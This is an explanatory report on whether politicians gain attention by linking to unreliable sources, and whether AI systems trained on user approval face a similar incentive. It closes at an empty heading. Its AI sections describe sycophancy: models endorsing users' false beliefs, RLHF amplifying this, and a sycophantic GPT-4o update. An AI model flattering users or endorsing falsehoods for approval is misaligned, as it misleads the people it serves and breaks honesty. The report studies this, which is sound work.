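# Attention Rewards for Low-Credibility Posts by Politicians, and Whether AI Systems Trained on User Approval Face the Same Incentive

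## Politicians' posts, audience reactions and AI training: the terms and the question

People respond to politicians' social media posts with likes, shares and comments, which help determine how many others see each post. Researchers have found that some American politicians get more of these reactions when they link to unreliable sources. People also rate what AI assistants tell them, for example with a thumbs-up, and developers use some of those ratings to train the models further. The question is whether AI systems that learn from user approval face a similar incentive to tell people things that are false.

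*Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (Biswas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2020 and 2021 the median Facebook post by a Republican state legislator drew 101 reactions, comments and shares, while the median post by one that linked to a website with a record of misleading stories drew 239. On Twitter the medians were 6 and 20. These are raw counts, and topic, timing or the legislators' popularity could explain part of the difference. An AI assistant can also be rewarded for unreliable content, as when a user who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia asks it to confirm this, and gives it a thumbs-up for agreeing. In that example the answer is false and the user liked it, but a legislator's link may lead to an accurate story, and people may react to the post without liking it.

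### Falsehood, unreliable sources, attention and approval

*Low-credibility content* means posts that link to sources which raters have judged to be frequently misleading. The label applies to the website rather than to the politician's own words, so it differs from a false claim, which is a statement that does not match the facts. Biswas and colleagues took their list of websites from earlier work based on the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets. The list includes outlets that mislead and excludes those that merely lean to one side.

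This kind of label can be wrong in either direction, since an unreliable outlet sometimes prints an accurate story and a politician can lie without linking to anything. A post that links to a bogus story to debunk it also counts as low-credibility. Biswas and colleagues deliberately kept such posts in because they also expose readers to the bad information.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give two reasons for judging a post by its source rather than by its individual claims. Researchers have no agreed definition of misinformation at the level of a single claim, and fact-checkers have not yet assessed a new post when it enters a feed, whereas the website already has a rating. Judging the source seems reasonable for research on thousands of posts, but coverage of the results tends to blur the difference between a low-credibility source and a false claim.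 PsyPost titled its article about the legislator study *Sharing false information online boosts visibility for Republican legislators, study finds*, although the researchers had checked where the links led, not whether the posts were true.

*Engagement* is the count of visible reactions to a post: likes, shares, comments and replies, friendly or hostile. *Visibility* is the attention that a post or a politician receives, which Biswas and colleagues measure by engagement. Their Facebook total includes "angry" and "sad" reactions as well as hearts, without separating positive from negative, because both contribute to a politician's reach. *Approval* means that the person reacting likes what they got, so an angry reply counts as engagement but not as approval.

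There is some evidence that content can attract attention without winning approval. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it picked for them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that feeds based on what people said they wanted resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than a random feed did. Rovine's *Insults Get Attention, Not Results, for Some U.S. Lawmakers* describes an analysis of more than 2.2 million public statements, which found that members of Congress who engage in personal insults gain media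 visibility but no electoral or financial reward.

The corresponding term for AI systems is *approval signal*, which means any record of users liking an AI response, when a developer uses that record to train or select a model. It may be a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or continued use. Continued use is a less certain sign of approval, because a person can keep talking to an assistant in order to argue with it. In that case, the signal is closer to attention.

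Approval is not a test of truth either. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training reward built at Meta from the heart reactions that users of the company's chatbot give to about one message in a thousand. Users often gave hearts to encouraging messages and friendly goodbyes, and also to factual answers they believed were correct. The model trained to predict hearts learned mostly about tone and was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

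*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user when accuracy or good judgement calls for something else. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a narrower definition that is easier to measure, in which the model endorses a false belief signalled in the user's message. The user may state the belief outright ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or build it into a question, such as why so-called experts lie about the climate. The definition excludes errors the model would also have made in answer to a neutral question.

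Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, uses a broader definition of sycophancy. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the company says it looked for willingness to push back, hold a position under challenge, praise in proportion to merit and speak frankly. By that standard, it found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Much of what people discuss under those two headings cannot be fact-checked. A model can therefore be sycophantic without saying anything false, so evidence about either sycophancy or falsehood is only partial evidence about the other.

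### How a feed turns reactions into reach

Most large feeds rank posts rather than simply showing them in the order they were written. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, says that Facebook's software gathers the posts available to a user, cuts them to about 500, predicts how the user would respond to each, and sorts them by a score. X, formerly Twitter, has published the form of its score. For each post, a model predicts the probability that the user will like it, repost it, reply to it and so on, and the system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Li and Gao report that in the 2023 version a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a 1% chance of a reply added as much to the score as a 27% chance of a like. The reply weight was the same whether the reply was furious or grateful. X lowered it to 5.0 in August 2026.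 X also gives negative weights to predicted blocks, mutes and reports, so some hostility counts against a post, but a predicted reply raises the post's score even if the reply is hostile.

People who see a highly ranked post react to it, their reactions inform later predictions, and the post or its author then reaches more people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* calls this a feedback loop and points out that the published code does not show how much it affects reach. Later releases have not solved this problem. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X published in 2025 and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, list or setting missing from the release. The parts that rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. A count of reactions to a politician's post therefore reflects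 both how readers felt about it and how many readers the platform gave it. Biswas and colleagues list promotion by the algorithm among the influences they could not measure.

Low-credibility content can also have a ranking advantage without being more popular overall. Li and Gao compared tweets about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on low-credibility tweets and 46.4% on high-credibility ones. Because the ranking score adds up different kinds of engagement, many likes and reposts can make up for few replies. In their simulations of X's ranking, this gave low-credibility tweets more exposure than they would have had under a rule that required some replies or quotations first. The result comes from a reconstruction of the ranking, not from X's own logs, but it shows why "gets more engagement" and "gets more reach" need separate evidence.

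### How reinforcement learning turns scores into behaviour

A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers to a question, and reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The developers give the model a prompt, it writes several responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. People cannot rate every response, so developers collect a sample of human judgements, often choices between two responses, and use it to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to score responses as the raters would. Training the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In the most common design, the difference between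 two scores represents the odds that raters will prefer one response to the other. Raters should choose a response that scores one point higher than another about 73% of the time.

Two further terms describe what happens to a false belief in this process. The *reward gap* is the average reward for responses that endorse a user's false belief minus the average reward for responses that correct it. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training or selection pushes the model towards high-reward responses. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised form of RLHF in which the trained model follows a simple rule:

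new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the optimisation pressure, and the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled so as to add up to one.

Suppose that before training, a model endorses the user's mistaken belief in 20% of its responses and corrects it in the other 80%, and that every endorsement scores one point more than every correction. Training then raises endorsements to about 40% with β at 1, and to about 65% with β at 2. If corrections score one point more instead, β at 1 lowers endorsements to about 8%. The same rule can therefore make the model more or less truthful, depending on which response scores higher. The starting rate also matters, because the rule has almost nothing to amplify in a model that practically never endorses the belief.

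A developer can also apply pressure without retraining by drawing several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Drawing more responses increases the pressure. Shapira and colleagues caution that under strong pressure, a few sycophantic responses with extremely high scores can raise sycophancy even where corrections score better on average. The average reward gap therefore reliably predicts whether sycophancy will rise only when the pressure is weak.

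### Three tests

Whether a reward for falsehood leads to more falsehood depends on three things, and it makes sense to check them in order.

1. *Does falsehood earn more of the reward?* A fair comparison holds the rest steady: the same politician on a similar topic at a similar time, or the same question to an assistant with one answer that endorses the mistake and one that corrects it. The reward gap is this test in the form of a number. Research on politicians usually has to make do with low-credibility links in place of false claims.

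2. *Does the actor change in response to the reward?* A legislator may never look at the numbers, or may post dubious links out of conviction and go on doing so whatever they bring. For a model the answer depends on where the signal goes. If it enters training, changing the model in the direction of the reward is the whole purpose of the exercise. A thumbs-up that the developer merely files away changes nothing.

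3. *Does anything else hold the actor back?* Reporters, opponents, voters and a politician's own scruples can all outweigh a few hundred extra likes. Biswas and colleagues chose state legislators partly because the press watches them less closely than national politicians. An assistant has no voters, but its developer can combine approval with other rewards, limit the optimisation pressure, or test the model before release. When OpenAI explained why its GPT-4o update of April 2025 had turned sycophantic, it suggested that the changes had weakened a primary reward signal "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

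If the answer to the first test is yes for politicians, it may still be no for AI, because the audiences and the content differ. A legislator posts to a crowd of followers and critics, and Biswas and colleagues found the extra attention among Republicans but not among Democrats, so the reward depends on the audience. An assistant usually answers one person, and either that person or a paid rater who did not ask the question may judge the answer. Legislators mostly link to stories about public controversies, which few readers will check. People ask assistants about such controversies too, but they also ask for computer code and arithmetic, where they may discover a pleasing mistake within minutes.

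The most important difference is probably the reward itself. Engagement rewards provocation because opponents' angry reactions add to the count, whereas an AI answer that infuriates the user is more likely to get a thumbs-down. Training on user approval therefore removes one way falsehoods are rewarded in politics. But falsehoods could still be rewarded when the user who grades the answer already believes them, which the legislator data cannot measure.

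## How to measure whether low-credibility posts win politicians more attention

The raw medians for Republican legislators cannot show that low-credibility links get them more engagement, because popularity, topic or timing could produce the same gap. A perfect test would show the same followers the same post at the same moment, once with each kind of link. Researchers can't do that with real politicians, so they compare posts that are as alike as possible except for the source they link to.

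Biswas and colleagues did this for American state legislators. They released the study as a preprint in 2024 and published it in June 2025 in the proceedings of ICWSM, a conference on the web and social media. The detailed figures come from the preprint, and the published abstract reports the same main findings.

### Who posts the links

The data cover nearly 4 million tweets and about 493,000 Facebook posts by more than 6,500 legislators in 2020 and 2021. In *Official yet questionable*, Tai, Buma and Desmarais had already studied legislators' tweets from the same two years and found that Republicans shared roughly ten times as much misinformation as Democrats. Biswas and colleagues reused that study's list of unreliable websites to identify low-credibility posts by their links. They found 6,848 such tweets and 4,141 such Facebook posts, at most about 1% of the total on either platform.

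| Party and platform | Legislators who posted such links | Low-credibility posts | Median engagement, low-credibility posts | Median engagement, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, Twitter | 40 | 6,660 | 20 | 6 |
| Republicans, Facebook | 567 | 4,027 | 239 | 101 |
| Democrats, Twitter | 19 | 188 | 4 | 8 |
| Democrats, Facebook | 83 | 114 | 78.5 | 58 |

The Republican tweets come from only 40 accounts, which posted an average of 167 each. The Republican Facebook posts come from 567 legislators, who posted about seven each and make up more than a third of the Republicans in the Facebook data. Facebook therefore gives a much better idea of how a typical Republican legislator fares. The Democratic figures rest on so few posts that a handful of unusual ones could change them.

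Simply including a link does not explain the Republican gap. On Twitter, posts with a link drew slightly more engagement than posts without one (a median of 9 against 7), but on Facebook they drew less (62 against 81). Topic is a more serious alternative explanation. Arizona had the highest rate of low-credibility posts on both platforms, largely because some of its Republican legislators kept sharing stories from unreliable outlets during the state's audit of the 2020 election. Posts about the audit might have drawn high engagement whatever they linked to.

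### Comparing a post with its author's usual engagement

Some legislators have a few hundred followers and others have a national audience, so a raw count of reactions says little about how well a post did. Biswas and colleagues adapted a measure from CrowdTangle, a tool that Meta used to offer for tracking posts, which compares each post with its author's recent record:

overperforming score = engagement on the post ÷ (author's median engagement over the previous 14 days + a constant)

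The constant is 10 on Twitter and 100 on Facebook, close to the typical legislator's daily average on each platform. A post "overperforms" if its score is above 1. Without the constant, five likes would look like going viral for a legislator whose posts usually get one.

To show the rough scale, the table below applies the formula to the party medians as if they belonged to one typical legislator. The results therefore illustrate the formula and are not findings of the study.

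| Party and platform | Low-credibility post | Its score | Score of an ordinary post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, Twitter | 20 ÷ (6 + 10) | 1.25 | 0.38 |
| Republican, Facebook | 239 ÷ (101 + 100) | 1.19 | 0.50 |
| Democrat, Twitter | 4 ÷ (8 + 10) | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Democrat, Facebook | 78.5 ÷ (58 + 100) | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The typical Republican low-credibility post scores above 1 on both platforms, while the typical Democratic one scores well below 1. But a score below 1 does not mean that the link reduced attention to the post, since an ordinary post also scores 0.5 or less. On Facebook, the typical Democratic low-credibility post still scores higher than an ordinary post by the same Democrat.

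The constant also makes it much harder for obscure legislators to overperform. A legislator whose tweets usually get 2 reactions needs more than 12, six times the usual number. One who usually gets 200 needs a little over 210, or 5% more than usual. Biswas and colleagues then reduced the score to a yes-or-no outcome, so a post that just passes the threshold counts the same as one that goes viral.

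### Pairing each post with a similar one

The score adjusts for differences in popularity between authors, but not for topic and only slightly for timing. To account for both, Biswas and colleagues looked for a matching post for each low-credibility post.

1. They kept posts of at least ten words, and drew the possible partners only from posts that also contained a link.
2. They described each post by its text, the headline of the linked page, the date, and traits of the author such as party, state, gender and ethnicity. A language model converted the words into numbers.
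3. They trained a neural network to predict, from this description, both whether a post was low-credibility and whether it would overperform. Anything that helps with both predictions, such as the topic of election fraud, could make the link look responsible for attention that the topic earned. The network condenses that information into a short numerical summary of each post.
4. They paired each low-credibility post with the ordinary post whose summary was closest, and dropped it if no summary was close enough.

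The estimated effect is the share of low-credibility posts that overperform minus the share of their partners that do. If 30 of 100 low-credibility posts overperformed and 22 of their 100 partners did, the effect would be eight percentage points.

Republicans' low-credibility posts overperformed more often than their partners on both platforms. On Twitter, the gain was larger for the most conservative quarter of Republican legislators. Democrats' low-credibility posts overperformed less often than their partners on Facebook, with no clear difference on Twitter. Biswas and colleagues place the Democrats' loss on Twitter in their discussion section, but their results section and chart of the estimates place it on Facebook, so the discussion is probably wrong on this point.

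The Republican result is more reliable. It also holds among legislators active on both platforms, whereas the Democrats' loss disappears in that group. The loss also contradicts the raw medians, which were higher for Democrats' low-credibility Facebook posts than for their ordinary ones. Pairing might have removed a misleading advantage, but it also shrank a very small sample. Only 1,583 low-credibility Facebook posts were paired, or 38% of the original number. If Democratic posts were paired at that rate, the estimate of their loss is based on about 44 posts.

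Pairing similar tweets can reverse a result, as it did for uncivil tweets. Software that detects insulting language flagged 24,242 tweets. In the raw data, these got a median of 14 reactions for Democrats, against their usual 8, and 7 for Republicans, against their usual 6. But when Biswas and colleagues paired them with similar civil tweets, the uncivil ones overperformed less often in both parties, and the gap was larger for Democrats. Legislators may be ruder about subjects that attract attention anyway, which could explain the raw numbers. The pairs still differed somewhat in party and state, so this comparison is less well controlled than the one for low-credibility links. It also measures reactions on Twitter, so it doesn't contradict Rovine's report that members of Congress who insult people gain media visibility.

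Pairing posts by headline could understate what a legislator gains by choosing an unreliable site. Such sites may attract readers precisely because their headlines are lurid, and comparing two posts that both have lurid headlines leaves out that part of the appeal. The researchers also could not measure outside events, advertising or promotion by the platform, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Yu-Ru Lin, one of the researchers, wrote in an article that PsyPost republished from The Conversation, a news site written by academics, that the method could estimate the visibility gained or lost "due solely to that harmful content". That claim is too strong given these unmeasured factors.

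### Legislators who post more of these links

Biswas and colleagues also examined whether legislators who post more low-credibility links get more engagement per post, averaged over all their posts. They used a regression to estimate how average engagement changes with the number of such links when party, gender, number of posts and several other characteristics stay the same. They measured both engagement and link counts in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely legislators differ from one another.

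The Twitter regression has one coefficient for low-credibility links, −0.268, and a second, +0.299, that applies only to Republicans. The first is the slope for Democrats. To get the slope for Republicans, one has to add the two:

−0.268 + 0.299 = +0.031

A Republican who posts one standard deviation more of these links therefore has average engagement 0.031 standard deviations higher, which is close to zero. The study's text gives the increase as 0.299, but that is the difference between the two parties' slopes. For legislators active on both platforms, the Republican slope is even smaller, at −0.335 + 0.351 = +0.016. The margin of error for these sums is unknown because it depends on how the errors in the two coefficients are correlated.

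Only 19 Democrats on Twitter posted any of these links, so the substantial penalty that the Democrats' slope suggests may be unreliable. Facebook had too few Democratic posts to estimate the parties separately. The Facebook slope was +0.079 for all legislators but −0.037 for those who also used Twitter. The account-level results are too unstable to support a claim that posting such links generally raises or lowers a legislator's standing.

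Low-credibility posts can draw more reactions even when the account-level slope is near zero. About 2.6% of Republican Facebook posts were low-credibility. The median low-credibility post drew 138 more reactions than the median ordinary post. If each low-credibility post gained that many, a legislator's average across all posts would rise by fewer than four reactions. Someone checking the reactions to today's post might notice a gain that they would miss in the year's average.

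The accounts' engagement also differs by party and platform for reasons unrelated to unreliable sources. Democrats get more engagement than Republicans on Twitter, and Republicans get more on Facebook, even among legislators who use both. The same politicians reach different audiences on different sites. Comparing a Republican's Facebook numbers with a Democrat's and crediting the difference to their links would therefore be misleading, and Biswas and colleagues rightly estimated the effect of the links within each party.

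### What the engagement count mixes together

The study's count of low-credibility links includes those that legislators posted to debunk them, which could affect the parties differently. If Democrats mostly link to unreliable sites to attack them and Republicans mostly link to them in agreement, the Democratic result would describe the reward for rebutting a dubious story and the Republican result the reward for spreading one. Biswas and colleagues report that the two parties include links in their posts at similar rates, but this does not show that they use unreliable links for the same purpose. Checking that would require reading the posts, which would not take long for the 302 Democratic ones across both platforms.

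Hostile reactions are more likely to distort measures of engagement on Facebook than on Twitter. On Facebook, likes made up 51.8% of engagement, shares 17.0% and comments 13.2%, which leaves about 18% for reactions such as "love", "sad" and "angry". Some of the Republican gain there could come from angry comments and reactions. On Twitter, retweets made up 97.7% of engagement and likes 2.3%, so angry replies can hardly account for the gain.

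Those Twitter proportions are odd, however, because tweets normally get more likes than retweets. The reason may be that the data include legislators' retweets of other people's posts. Twitter's data service gave each such retweet the original post's retweet count and no likes. If so, some of the attention credited to a state legislator went to whoever wrote the original, perhaps a national figure with millions of followers. This possibility is another reason to put more weight on the Facebook result.

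The platform's ranking is harder to account for. Biswas and colleagues had no data on how many people saw each post, so they could not tell whether readers reacted more readily to low-credibility posts or the platform showed those posts to more people. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether readers prefer this material, though it may not matter to a legislator who only wants to be noticed.

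### The same users on seven platforms

A much larger dataset on ordinary users helps with the question of ranking. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) covers nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites, most of them from January 2024. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. Each site had a quality rating between 0 and 1 that combined judgements by fact-checkers, journalists and academics. Engagement meant likes plus reshares, so angry comments did not count.

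Mosleh and colleagues compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts, to test whether a person's posts do better when they link to worse sources. Someone with a million followers gets more likes than someone with fifty whatever they post, and this method removes all such lasting differences between people. Users who always link to sites of the same quality add almost no information, so the result describes people who link to sites of varying quality.

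On all seven platforms, including the left-leaning ones, the same user's links to lower-quality sites got more likes and reshares than their links to higher-quality sites. Links to the worst sites got about 7% more on average than the same user's links to the best, though the size of the difference may have varied a little between platforms.

Ranking cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. On X, the only one of the seven platforms where the researchers could see view counts, users' lower-quality links also got more views. That relationship was only about a fifth as strong as the one for engagement, so the extra reactions did not come mainly from extra viewers. Readers seem somewhat more willing to like or reshare these links when they see them.

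Low-credibility posts might get more engagement partly because links to prominent newspapers get less. Mosleh and colleagues found that the gap came more from weak engagement with links to outlets such as *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Reuters than from unusually high engagement with the least credible sites. Paywalls did not explain the weak engagement, but followers may have already seen the stories or found them less novel or less outrageous. The person posting has the same incentive either way, but the pattern does not show that readers are drawn to falsehoods.

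Topic and timing could still affect the result, because the comparison holds the user fixed but not the subject of the post. The same user might link to a major newspaper about the budget and to an obscure site about a scandal. Biswas and colleagues tried to match the text and the date, so the two studies have somewhat different weaknesses. It is reassuring that both find a gain, at least for Republicans.

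#### Why other comparisons favour reliable news

Studies that compare posts across all users often find that more credible posts get more attention. In *Friends as Sensors*, Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026) examined tweets from around the 2024 US election and found that links to more reliable outlets got more views, with correlations of 0.24 among well-connected accounts and 0.21 among randomly chosen ones. Li and Gao found that high-credibility tweets drew more engagement in total. Mosleh and colleagues also report that reliable news is far more common and gets far more engagement overall.

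These findings are compatible with a gain for low-quality links. For example, a newspaper's account might post only reliable links and get 1,000 reactions to each, while a private user gets 10 reactions to a reliable link and 11 to an unreliable one. Across all posts, reliable links would average far more reactions, even though the private user gets 10% more with unreliable ones. To decide whether a politician has an incentive, we should compare posts by the same person, because a state senator who links to *The New York Times* does not gain its audience.

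### Why Democrats may not gain from the same links

Low-quality links win users more attention even on left-leaning platforms, but they do not do so for Democratic legislators. These two results are easier to reconcile than they seem.

The overperforming score can miss a gain of 7%. Using the party medians, a Democrat's tweet needs more than 18 reactions to overperform, so a 7% increase would only change the outcome for a tweet that would otherwise have gotten 17 or 18. Democrats on Twitter could therefore have had a gain as large as the one Mosleh and colleagues found, even though the sample of at most 188 tweets showed no clear effect. The Republican gain may well be larger than 7%, since even this coarse measure picked it up.

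Political agreement probably also matters. Mosleh and colleagues found that news got more engagement when its political leaning matched that of most news on the platform, and that right-wing news had no general advantage. Across the seven platforms, the correlation between the platform's average leaning and the advantage for conservative news was 0.78. Low-quality sites are mostly on the right. Angermaier and colleagues used scores from NewsGuard, which rates news sites from 0 to 100. Among well-connected accounts, the middle half of tweets linking to right-leaning outlets had scores between 20 and 69.5, compared with 87.5 to 100 for left-leaning outlets.

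When Republican legislators post a low-credibility link, they are usually sharing material from their own side, so they may gain from both its appeal and its politics. Democrats who link to the same site are sharing material from the opposing side or rebutting it, which could cancel any small gain from the material's appeal. No study has tested this explanation directly on legislators, but it fits the finding that the most conservative Republicans gained most on Twitter, if their followers are also the most conservative.

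Other evidence suggests that the two parties' audiences respond differently to cross-party posts. *From Attention to Dialogue* (2026), a study of such posts by politicians, found that Democrats got less engagement when they retweeted Republicans, which is consistent with followers disliking the other side's material. But Republicans got more engagement when they engaged with Democratic posts. Engagement alone cannot show whether Republican followers welcomed the exchange or enjoyed an attack on an opponent. Either way, a rule that audiences reward their own side and ignore the other would not fully explain these results.

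The ratings themselves may also be biased. If raters mark down right-wing sites unfairly, "low-credibility" partly means "conservative", and the Republican gain is partly a gain for conservative news among conservative readers. Mosleh and colleagues consider this unlikely, because politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate sites much as professional fact-checkers do. Their result also held when they controlled for the site's political leaning. Biswas and colleagues did not make that adjustment, although their matching on text and headlines should remove some of the difference in political leaning.

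### National politicians and other countries

Earlier studies mostly measured how often politicians post unreliable links, not what they gain by posting them. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2022) covers 3.4 million tweets by members of the US Congress and the German and British parliaments from January 2016 to March 2022. It classed a site as untrustworthy if NewsGuard scored it below 60. Such sites made up 3.86% of the rated links that Republicans in Congress posted and 0.43% of those that Democrats posted. The Republican share grew from 2.4% in 2016–2018 to 5.5% in 2020–2022, while the Democratic share stayed at about 0.4%.

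The share was much lower for the large conservative parties in Germany and Britain, at 0.18% for the CDU/CSU and 0.25% for the Conservatives. Germany's far-right AfD had a much higher share than these two, but it fell from 8.3% to 6.4% over the same period. Growing attention could explain the Republicans' increase, but so could changes in who was elected or in what they believed, and a count of links is not enough to separate these explanations.

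*Crisis, country, and party lines* (Yu, Domahidi and colleagues, 2026) added engagement, measured in likes and retweets, to this kind of comparison. It covered tweets from 2020 and 2021 by 3,277 politicians, most of them national legislators, in the United States, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom. It also used a NewsGuard score of 60 as the cutoff for low credibility.

| Country | Low-credibility tweets | Average engagement relative to reliable links |
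|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,767 | 2.55 times |
| Italy | 5,888 | 1.09 times |
| Germany | 1,027 | 0.38 times |
| United Kingdom | 380 | 0.20 times |

The American figure suggests that the pattern among state legislators extends to national politics, where the press pays closer attention. But these ratios compare different politicians. If one famous senator posted most of a country's low-credibility links and got 1,000 reactions to every post, the ratio would be high even though the links gained the senator no extra reactions. In Germany, AfD politicians posted 951 of the 1,027 low-credibility tweets, so the German ratio mostly compares the AfD's audience with everyone else's. It could be low simply because AfD politicians got fewer reactions than, say, government ministers.

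Yu and colleagues found that Republicans' low-credibility tweets got more engagement than Democrats', but this does not show whether either party's low-credibility tweets got more engagement than its reliable ones. Engagement can also differ between right-wing parties. In Italy, politicians from Fratelli d'Italia posted more low-credibility links than those from Lega, but Lega's were more likely to attract high engagement. In all four countries, low-credibility tweets about COVID-19 got less engagement on average than those about other subjects.

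A stronger study of national politicians would divide each tweet's engagement by its author's usual level, as Biswas and colleagues did, or compare each politician's posts only with their own other posts, as Mosleh and colleagues did. For now, the evidence that low-credibility posts win more attention is considerably stronger for Republican state legislators than for members of Congress, and weakest for politicians in Europe.

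It is also unclear how well results from 2020 and 2021 apply today. Those years included the pandemic, a disputed presidential election and the attack on the Capitol, and Twitter has since changed its owner, its name and how it ranks posts. Visibility on the platform can shift within months. Angermaier and colleagues found that between June and October 2024, views per tweet for links to right-leaning outlets rose about 2.5-fold among well-connected accounts, while views for links to left-leaning outlets barely changed. They could not tell whether the cause was the ranking, advertising or voters' excitement about the election. Mosleh and colleagues' data are also from 2024 but don't cover Facebook, where the evidence about legislators is strongest. In 2025 Lin wrote that the team planned to check whether the Republican gain had lasted, and whether people who react to these posts are endorsing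 them, sharing them in outrage or trying to correct them.

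## How to tell whether politicians change what they post to get attention

Republican state legislators probably got more attention when they linked to unreliable sites, but the attention affects what they post only if they respond to it. Most research on how politicians respond to feedback concerns rudeness, choice of topic, and posts addressed to the other party. It is still useful here because the process would be the same for low-credibility links. A politician would post something, see the reaction, and post more of what got a good one.

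### What a test has to show

Suppose a legislator posts a story about an election audit, gets ten times the usual number of reactions, and posts three more the next week. The reactions may have encouraged the legislator, or the audit may have stayed in the news, which would explain both the first post's popularity and the three later posts. A researcher can distinguish between these explanations by finding another legislator who posted about the audit in the same week and got little response. If the first legislator keeps posting about it and the second stops, the reactions are a better explanation than the news.

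The test also has to follow the same people over time, because a legislature can become ruder when rude candidates replace polite ones at an election, even if no member's behavior changes. And it has to measure feedback on the specific kind of post being studied. If a legislator shares more dubious links after a week in which all their posts did well, that doesn't show they learned that dubious links attract more attention.

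### Rude tweets in Congress

*Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress from 2009 to 2019. The researchers scored each tweet with Perspective API, Google software that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text rude or disrespectful. The average score rose 23%, from 11.8 to 14.5 on a scale of 100. About 70% of the yearly rise remained when they allowed for each politician's usual level of rudeness, so turnover in Congress cannot explain all of it.

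The reward for incivility grew over the same period. According to the researchers' model, a tweet with the highest possible incivility score got about twice as many retweets in 2009 as one with the lowest, and nearly 15 times as many in 2019. For likes, the ratio grew from 1.3 to nearly 8.

Frimer and colleagues first used a mediation analysis to link the rise in incivility to the growing reward for it. They estimated how fast incivility rose, with and without controlling for the reward. Controlling for likes reduced the estimated rise by 74%, and controlling for retweets eliminated it. This would happen if the reward caused the rise, but also if something else drove both. Growing partisanship and changes in the age, sex and race of members explained much less of the rise, which is some evidence that the reward caused it, but the analysis doesn't show whether the reward or the incivility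 increased first.

Their second test used the order of events. For each politician, they took 50 consecutive tweets and measured how strongly likes rose with incivility. They then checked whether the next 50 tweets were ruder:

incivility of next 50 tweets = a × incivility of last 50 + b × (extra likes per point of incivility in last 50) + error

Suppose a representative is equally rude in two stretches of tweets, but the rude tweets get far more likes than the polite ones in the first stretch and about as many in the second. If the representative then becomes ruder after the first stretch than after the second, b is positive. The researchers estimated b at 3.51 for likes and 4.34 for retweets, and they got similar results with stretches of 30 and 80 tweets. Because each coefficient multiplies a slope, the direction of the change is easier to interpret than its size.

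This test is better than the mediation analysis, but it doesn't hold events constant. A presidential announcement that infuriates a representative's followers can make rude tweets unusually popular one week and still provoke the representative the next week. The equation has no term for topic or date to remove this effect. This matters because tweets about Donald Trump accounted for much of the rise in rudeness, as Robb Willer, one of the researchers, explained in SPSP's *American Politicians Have Become Less Civil on Twitter Over Time*.

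Frimer and colleagues also looked at settings without likes. Incivility did not rise in congressional floor speeches between 1995 and 2020, or in presidential debates between 1976 and 2016, and may even have fallen. This makes it less likely that politicians became ruder everywhere. But likes are not the only difference between Twitter and the House floor. The researchers point out that people may also be less inhibited when their opponent is not in the room. Ordinary American Twitter users became ruder too, by 28%, though controlling for this hardly changed the estimated rise among members of Congress.

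### Spanish politicians and women's issues

The study closest to the ideal test is *How Politicians Learn from Citizens' Feedback*, by Schöll, Gallego and Le Mens. It covers 1,265 members of Spain's national and regional parliaments and more than 1.5 million of their tweets from 2016 to 2019. It examines whether politicians wrote more about gender issues after their tweets on that subject had done well.

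They assumed that a politician carries around a rough impression of how popular each subject is and revises it a little after every tweet on it:

new impression = 0.93 × old impression + 0.07 × latest feedback

The weight of 0.07 fitted the data best. At that weight, the influence of a single viral tweet halves after about ten more tweets on the subject. Feedback here means retweets relative to what the same politician usually got around that time, so that famous politicians' higher retweet counts do not dominate the results.

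The researchers then compared each politician across months and removed the effects of anything that affected all politicians in a given month, such as International Women's Day. When the impression of gender issues improved by one standard deviation relative to other subjects, the share of politicians' tweets about gender rose by 7.7%. This was an increase of about one percentage point for women and a quarter of a point for men, who wrote about gender much less.

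Schöll and colleagues also repeated the analysis after replacing each politician's feedback with that of a randomly chosen colleague of the same sex, for the same subject and month, and the effect disappeared. If national events had produced the original result, a colleague's feedback should have predicted a politician's behaviour nearly as well as the politician's own. The test doesn't rule out the influence of events that concern only one politician. For example, a member who sponsors an equality bill may get more retweets on the subject and also keep writing about it, regardless of the retweets.

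Politicians seem to learn from feedback, but the effect is small. Women's tweets on gender did better than their other tweets by 0.28 standard deviations. Based on the study's estimates, that advantage adds about 0.3 percentage points to the share of tweets that women devote to gender. Women devoted 11.2% of their tweets to gender and men 3.4%, so feedback explains very little of the gap. The evidence is also about choosing a subject, which is less damaging to a politician than being caught sharing a false story.

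### Cross-party posts by state legislators

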